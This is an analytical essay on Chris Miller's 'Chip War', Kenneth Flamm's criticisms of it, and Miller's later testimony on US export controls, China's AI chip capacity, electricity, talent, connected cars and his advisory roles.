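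The book leaves out the learning curve. The cost of making a chip falls as a company's total output grows, because engineers learn from each batch how to avoid defects, so companies that start early keep an advantage. Flamm points out that private firms also tried to let others pay for the research and then copy quickly, and that they usually did badly. If he is right, the Soviet order to copy looks less like one official's blunder, which is how Flamm thinks the book presents it. Miller does know about the learning curve, since he told Klein that TSMC improves its technology faster because it makes more chips and gets data from each one. Including it would have strengthened his argument about the Soviet Union, because a country that makes few chips learns slowly.

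Flamm also wants more on SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip companies that the US government helped to fund from the late 1980s. Miller's account stops in 1990 with the death of Noyce, its first chief executive, but SEMATECH continued for nearly two more decades. It later helped coordinate an effort to cut the time between generations of chipmaking equipment from three years to two. American firms regained the lead from Japan in the 1990s. Miller credits this to Micron, a maker of memory chips, which Flamm finds implausible because most of the growth came from other kinds of chip. In his Analyse Asia interview, Miller gave an explanation closer to Flamm's, that Intel switched from memory chips to microprocessors for personal computers.

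Flamm's complaint that the industry's growing concentration "goes unnoticed" in the book is only partly fair, since Miller's whole argument about chokepoints depends on how few companies are left. In 1965 there were 17 American chip producers, and a leading production line cost about $1 million. By 2001 about three dozen companies worldwide made leading-edge chips, in factories that cost $2 billion. Today three companies do, and a line costs around $15 billion. Flamm can reasonably ask for more on how rising costs drove the others out.

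Flamm's doubts about the Soviet story are more serious. American intelligence agencies disagreed about Soviet chips. The CIA was dismissive, but it was mostly comparing chips on commercial sale, and its analysts warned that they had seldom seen laboratory models or military prototypes. The National Security Agency rated Soviet chips more highly. In the mid-1980s it found that typewriters at the American embassy in Moscow contained bugs that recorded what staff typed. The bugs dated from the mid-1970s, and their circuits reportedly impressed the agency's engineers.

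Miller argues that the Soviets could not make good chips in quantity, and a few excellent spying devices do not refute that. But Flamm also cites CIA estimates that the Soviet Union imported enough equipment and materials to meet its military needs, at very high cost, and that civilian industry suffered most. Those estimates are hard to reconcile with Miller's claim that the chip industry ultimately failed the Soviet military. The fears of Soviet officials support Miller on missile accuracy, because they show that the people who had to plan for the gap believed it was real, but they do not show how much of it was due to chips.

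### Why would export controls work on China if they failed on Moscow?

Flamm also accuses Miller of inconsistency. Miller thinks people overstate how much Western export controls slowed the Soviet Union, but when he turns to China, he writes that such restrictions "could also be a devastatingly powerful weapon". Flamm says this leaves the reader wondering what changed.

Miller finished the book months before the October 2022 rules, so he must have been judging by earlier cases. One involved Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker accused of using technology stolen from Micron. The Trump administration cut Jinhua off from American machines, which by Miller's account put it out of business overnight.

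Miller does not seem to have answered Flamm directly, but his account of the supply chain suggests a reply. When chipmakers still produced most of their own materials and machines, no outside supplier could stop a factory by refusing to sell. Now a few specialists do that work. Miller told his UCLA audience that three American companies make most of the design software and that five companies dominate the machine tools. Only one, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the smallest patterns. Flamm himself describes the start of this change when he writes that the Soviets had to import more kinds of things as equipment and materials became separate industries.

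Both of Miller's statements could be true, because the two countries' other problems differ. If a small market and a habit of copying were enough to keep the Soviet Union behind, export controls could not have set it back much further. China has an enormous electronics industry that sells to the whole world, so imported machines are a larger part of what it lacks.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, casts doubt on the second. It finds that CoCom, which coordinated the Cold War export controls of the United States and its allies, did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. This supports what Miller says about Moscow. But the article also finds that today's controls are similarly porous and that China is better at evading controls than the Soviet Union was.

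How far this damages Miller's position depends on the product. ASML makes only dozens of its most advanced machines a year, and each takes several aircraft to move and needs the company's staff on site to keep running. Miller told Smith that the chance of China buying one through a third country was close to zero. A finished chip is much easier to move, as Malin showed when he carried one home from Pennsylvania. The split into specialised firms is therefore a good answer to Flamm for machines but a much weaker one for chips.

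## What has Miller argued about chips, China and AI since the book?

In his Senate testimony of 2 December 2025, Miller argued that leadership in AI depends on computing power, electrical power and brain power. He thought the United States had a commanding lead in computing power and China a substantial one in electricity. He thought America probably still led in brain power, but by a shrinking margin. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had released its R1 model less than a year earlier, and the model's quality had sent American technology shares down sharply. Miller thought people had made too much of R1 but considered Chinese AI highly competitive in many areas.

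### How far behind is China in chips?

Miller took his main figure from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that had reviewed the credible estimates of Chinese AI chip production. The median estimates put China's capacity to make sub-7nm chips in 2026 and 2027 at under 5% of the West's. "Sub-7nm" is the industry's label for its most advanced manufacturing generations, which fit the most transistors into a given area. Miller called having only 5% of the world's AI compute "a major roadblock" for China, which makes up around 20% of the world economy.

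The estimate does not quite support that conclusion, because it covers only what Chinese factories can make. Chinese companies also import chips, smuggle them and rent them abroad. Miller had given some of the numbers himself that July, in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). The US Commerce Secretary estimated that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce only 200,000 in 2025. In 2024, China had legally imported about a million Nvidia chips that Nvidia had downgraded for the Chinese market. The 5% figure better indicates how little compute China could supply if every other source closed.

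Even Huawei's chips were largely foreign. Miller told the senators that most or all of their high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, came from South Korea, and that most or all of the processors were smuggled from Taiwan. Until 2024 Huawei worked with a shell company that illegally obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Miller wrote in July 2025 that this company was a bigger supplier to Huawei than China's own factories.

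Yet he also told the senators that he saw no evidence of smuggling on a scale that affects the strategic balance. He was apparently thinking of finished Nvidia chips, since he argued that nobody could smuggle enough of them to fill vast data centres. But Huawei's Taiwanese processors were contraband too, and by Miller's own account Huawei, China's best AI chipmaker, could hardly have managed without them.

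On Arm's podcast in January 2025, Miller had measured the gap in years instead. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had begun making 7nm chips in fairly high volume in 2024, about five years after TSMC. The gap had been about that long for some 15 years. This is a good reason not to expect China to catch up soon, but weak evidence that export controls work, because the gap was about as wide long before Washington tightened them.

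Miller's argument for the controls depends more on what SMIC would have done without them. In 2018 the United States began pressing the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling SMIC an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which SMIC would otherwise have received in 2019. Miller thinks SMIC would have bought many more with state support and become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. Western companies would then have expected lower profits and invested less.

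Nobody can test this directly, but Miller points out that much the same thing has happened with older chips, which China could freely buy the tools to make. He considers that a danger in itself, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *China's legacy chip dominance poses 'severe' threat, warns author of 'Chip War'*.

### Electricity and people

Miller said that the United States already could not make full use of its chips because power was hard to find. American data centres used around 4% of the country's electricity in 2024, and the Department of Energy estimates that they could use 12% by 2028. In Virginia, large data centres reportedly wait up to seven years for a grid connection. China is adding coal, nuclear and solar capacity faster than any other major country, and some analysts expect it to have 400 gigawatts of spare capacity by 2030. Miller recommended faster permits for power plants and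 transmission lines.

His evidence on brain power was a 2023 estimate of where the world's leading AI researchers came from and where they worked.

| Country | Share of leading researchers who came from there | Share who worked there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 42% |
| China | 47% | 28% |

Miller concluded that around 40% of the leading Chinese researchers worked in the United States. The table shows only that about 40% or more worked outside China, and some of them were presumably in Europe or elsewhere in Asia. Still, the United States clearly attracted a lot of Chinese talent, since 38% of the leading researchers at its universities were Chinese and 37% were American.

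Miller thinks this flow is drying up. China has discouraged some researchers from going abroad, and the pandemic kept a cohort of students at home, including many of the young people who built DeepSeek's models. Chinese authorities have reportedly taken the passports of DeepSeek researchers. Beijing was also considering a new visa to attract foreign engineers, while Washington had made it harder for them to come to the United States. Miller told Congress that strengthening the American lead in talent was the easiest way for public policy to help. He still held this view in February 2026, when, according to Regan's account of his Carnegie Mellon talk, he described the movement of talent from China as the greatest win for the United States.

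### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

In July 2025 Miller judged that restrictions on chipmaking machines had badly hurt China's chip industry, but that restrictions on AI chips had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. These models scored about as well as American ones on standard benchmarks. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had complained, however, that the bans on chips were the company's real problem.

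Miller thought the controls might matter more for deployment, because serving millions of users also takes chips. DeepSeek had to restrict access to R1 after its release, presumably for lack of computing power. But he was puzzled by reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle. He blamed some of this on badly run data centres owned by state companies, and wondered whether the controls had prompted those companies to buy chips for political reasons. He admitted the evidence for this was weak.

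Six months later he gave the chip shortage more weight. In a Barron's article on the anniversary of R1, excerpted by Tufts University, Miller noted that DeepSeek itself had cited its "lower training FLOPs", meaning fewer calculations in training, to explain why the best American models were pulling away from open-source ones. Miller took this to mean that a lack of chips explained at least part of the gap. At Carnegie Mellon the next month he went further and suggested that without controls China might already be a global leader in AI.

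This is more a change of emphasis than a reversal, since Miller had warned in July that the gap could grow within a year or two as American companies built larger data centres. DeepSeek's account is useful evidence because the company knows its own training runs, although a company that has fallen behind would probably prefer to attribute this to its equipment rather than to its engineers.

Other Chinese researchers said similar things. In January 2026, testimony to a House committee published by the think tank FDD (2026) quoted Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba. Because compute was scarce, Lin saw at most a 20% chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese within five years.

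Diane Staheli of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, who testified on the same panel as Miller that April, said, however, that the gap was narrowing, even though export controls had slowed China's most advanced models. In USCC's *April 30 2026 Hearing Transcript* (2026), she credits Chinese labs with getting more out of their hardware. She also mentions distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation explains much of China's progress, benchmark scores may understate how much the shortage of chips has held its labs back.

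### What happened after the testimony?

Miller had warned the senators that large sales of advanced chips to China would undermine America's lead in computing power. Within about a week, President Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than those Nvidia had designed for China. According to the speakers' bureau WWSG, Miller responded with an article arguing that the decision put national security and the American AI industry at risk.

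The expected sales did not follow. In January 2026 Beijing ordered a block on H200 imports and told companies to avoid buying the chips unless necessary, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. On 22 April the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Nvidia had not sold any to China, so Miller's warning was still untested that spring. Beijing's refusal suggests that it was willing to accept a shortage of compute to build up its own chipmakers.

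The smuggling cases are harder to interpret. In March 2026 the Justice Department announced a $2.5 billion case, which would be the largest export-control violation in American history, according to *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement* (Moolenaar, 2026). At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, that sum would buy about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the million or so weaker ones China imported legally in 2024. One case of this size is compatible with Miller's view that smuggling does not alter the strategic balance, but several more undetected cases might not be.

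Miller had also mentioned reports that Chinese companies were training advanced models in data centres abroad because they could not get enough chips at home. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

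If Moonshot is right, Chinese models kept up in 2025 partly because their developers could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. That would help explain why Miller found so little effect on model quality that July. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether blocking these rentals will widen the gap.

### The case against export controls

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) was published while Congress was considering a bill to make companies verify where their AI chips end up. It argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling and gaps in enforcement. Its more fundamental objection is that the policy relies too heavily on hardware when progress in AI increasingly comes from elsewhere.

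Miller had anticipated this objection in the Senate, where he listed better software as one of four risks to the American lead. He answered that the big technology companies in both countries were still spending heavily on data centres, so they evidently believed that the quantity of compute would matter. That spending is reasonable evidence of what the companies expect, though they could all be wrong. It doesn't show how far behind a country can be in hardware and still build good models. Miller's own assessment of July 2025 suggests that a country could be quite far behind and still do so.

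According to Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working*, supporters of looser controls argue that selling older Nvidia chips to China keeps its developers dependent on Nvidia's software, whereas a ban pushes them towards Huawei. Miller replies that Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips because Huawei cannot make enough of its own, since SMIC lacks the best chipmaking machines. On his view, restricting those machines does more to keep China dependent than selling it chips could.

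China's dependence does seem to be falling. Eye on China reports that the country met 41% of its own demand for AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020. This need not contradict the 5% estimate, because 41% is a share of what China uses and 5% is a comparison with what the West can make. The 41% may also include chips that Huawei sells with Taiwanese processors inside.

Miller does not oppose all exports. He told the Senate that selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with security controls, made those countries less likely to build data centres around Chinese chips. He agreed with Trump administration officials that China might one day flood other markets with cheap AI chips, but saw little sign of it yet. By July 2025, the only overseas deal he had found was for 3,000 Huawei chips in Malaysia, and the Malaysian government later retracted the announcement.

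### What does Miller expect from AI?

Miller told the senators that he was sceptical of an "AGI threshold", by which he meant a sudden leap in technological progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Miller expects AI to transform the economy through many uses over many years.

When Rene Haas of Arm asked whether he was an AI optimist, Miller replied that he was "broadly an optimist". His main worry was whether companies could turn so much investment into products that people would pay for. On jobs, he recalled that people had expected VisiCalc, an early spreadsheet, to be catastrophic for accountants, and said that the profession had thrived instead. He thought AI would mostly take over the tedious parts of people's work. He does not discuss AI alignment or the risk of an AI catastrophe in the testimony, articles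 and talks described here.

This gradual view affects how much the controls are worth. If AI were about to make a sudden leap, even a few months' lead in compute might be decisive, and leaky controls could be worth having. If AI matters mainly through everyday use, a country can do well with models that are slightly behind. Miller wrote in July 2025 that China is probably better placed in a world that rewards specialised tools, because such tools may need less compute. His strongest argument for controls in that world is that every economy will rely on data centres, which gives the countries that can equip them a chokepoint over the rest.

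AI has improved very quickly since the testimony. The evaluation group METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that this length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. METR has also estimated that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably in large part because AI is helping with the research. People who expect a sudden leap in AI usually predict that kind of feedback.

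Adoption has been slower, which fits Miller's expectations better. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI. None of this proves that a threshold is coming, but Miller's scepticism looks less justified than it did in December 2025.

### From chips to cars

Miller's most recent testimony, given to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) on 30 April 2026, was mostly about cars. He called the modern car a "sensor platform" that gathers data about its driver and everything it passes. A foreign intelligence service could use the cameras to see who visits a sensitive site. Someone who controlled the software might be able to stop thousands of cars at once or make a battery catch fire.

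He favoured narrow bans on risky parts and software. The Commerce Department can impose these under an executive order, and he wanted Congress to write that power into law. He did not want to stop companies from collecting the data, because they need it to develop self-driving cars. He did not think tariffs would help, because American and European cars can also contain Chinese components. He also asked for a review of the risks of Chinese equipment in American data centres.

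At Carnegie Mellon that February, Miller had said that access was the main concern about semiconductors and that trust would replace it. His worry about cars follows from that. Unlike export controls, which aim to keep American technology from China, the rules he discussed in April aim to keep Chinese technology out of American systems.

He has also become less sure that profits are a good measure of national strength. In December he cited TSMC's market value, more than ten times SMIC's, as a sign that investors expected the Western lead to last. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, from early 2026, he asked whether geopolitical power might be more closely linked to manufacturing output than to market value. He pointed out that a country that prepares only for peace may have to back down early in a crisis. But he agreed with Kim, a former chief economist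 of the US government's chip subsidy programme, that it would make no sense to spend $3 trillion insuring against a war that might never happen.

### Which companies does Miller advise?

According to the biography that Arm published with its January 2025 podcast, Miller advised businesses and asset managers at Greenmantle, a consultancy founded by his former teacher Niall Ferguson. It also says he sat on McKinsey's Geopolitics Advisory Council and advised investors and technology startups, including semiconductor companies. The undated biography on Miller's website lists Greenmantle and the startups but not McKinsey, so he may have left the council or omitted it.

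The quantum computing company PsiQuantum has a profile of Miller on its website, *Dr. Chris Miller*, which is also undated. It mentions Greenmantle and his work for startups and investors, but not what he does for PsiQuantum. In early 2026 he and Josh Zoffer wrote a Washington Post article urging the United States to secure its supply chains for quantum computing. Reletter's *Chris Miller's Newsletter* lists the article among his recent posts.

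These roles may matter to readers because the policies Miller recommends can make or lose money for the kinds of company he advises. Export controls cost some chip companies sales and shield others from Chinese competitors, while political tension creates business for consultancies that advise on it. These companies would not all benefit from the same policies, and nothing here shows that their interests have shaped his views. But the title page of his Senate statement and the short biography that the USCC published list only his posts at Fletcher and AEI and omit his work for companies.
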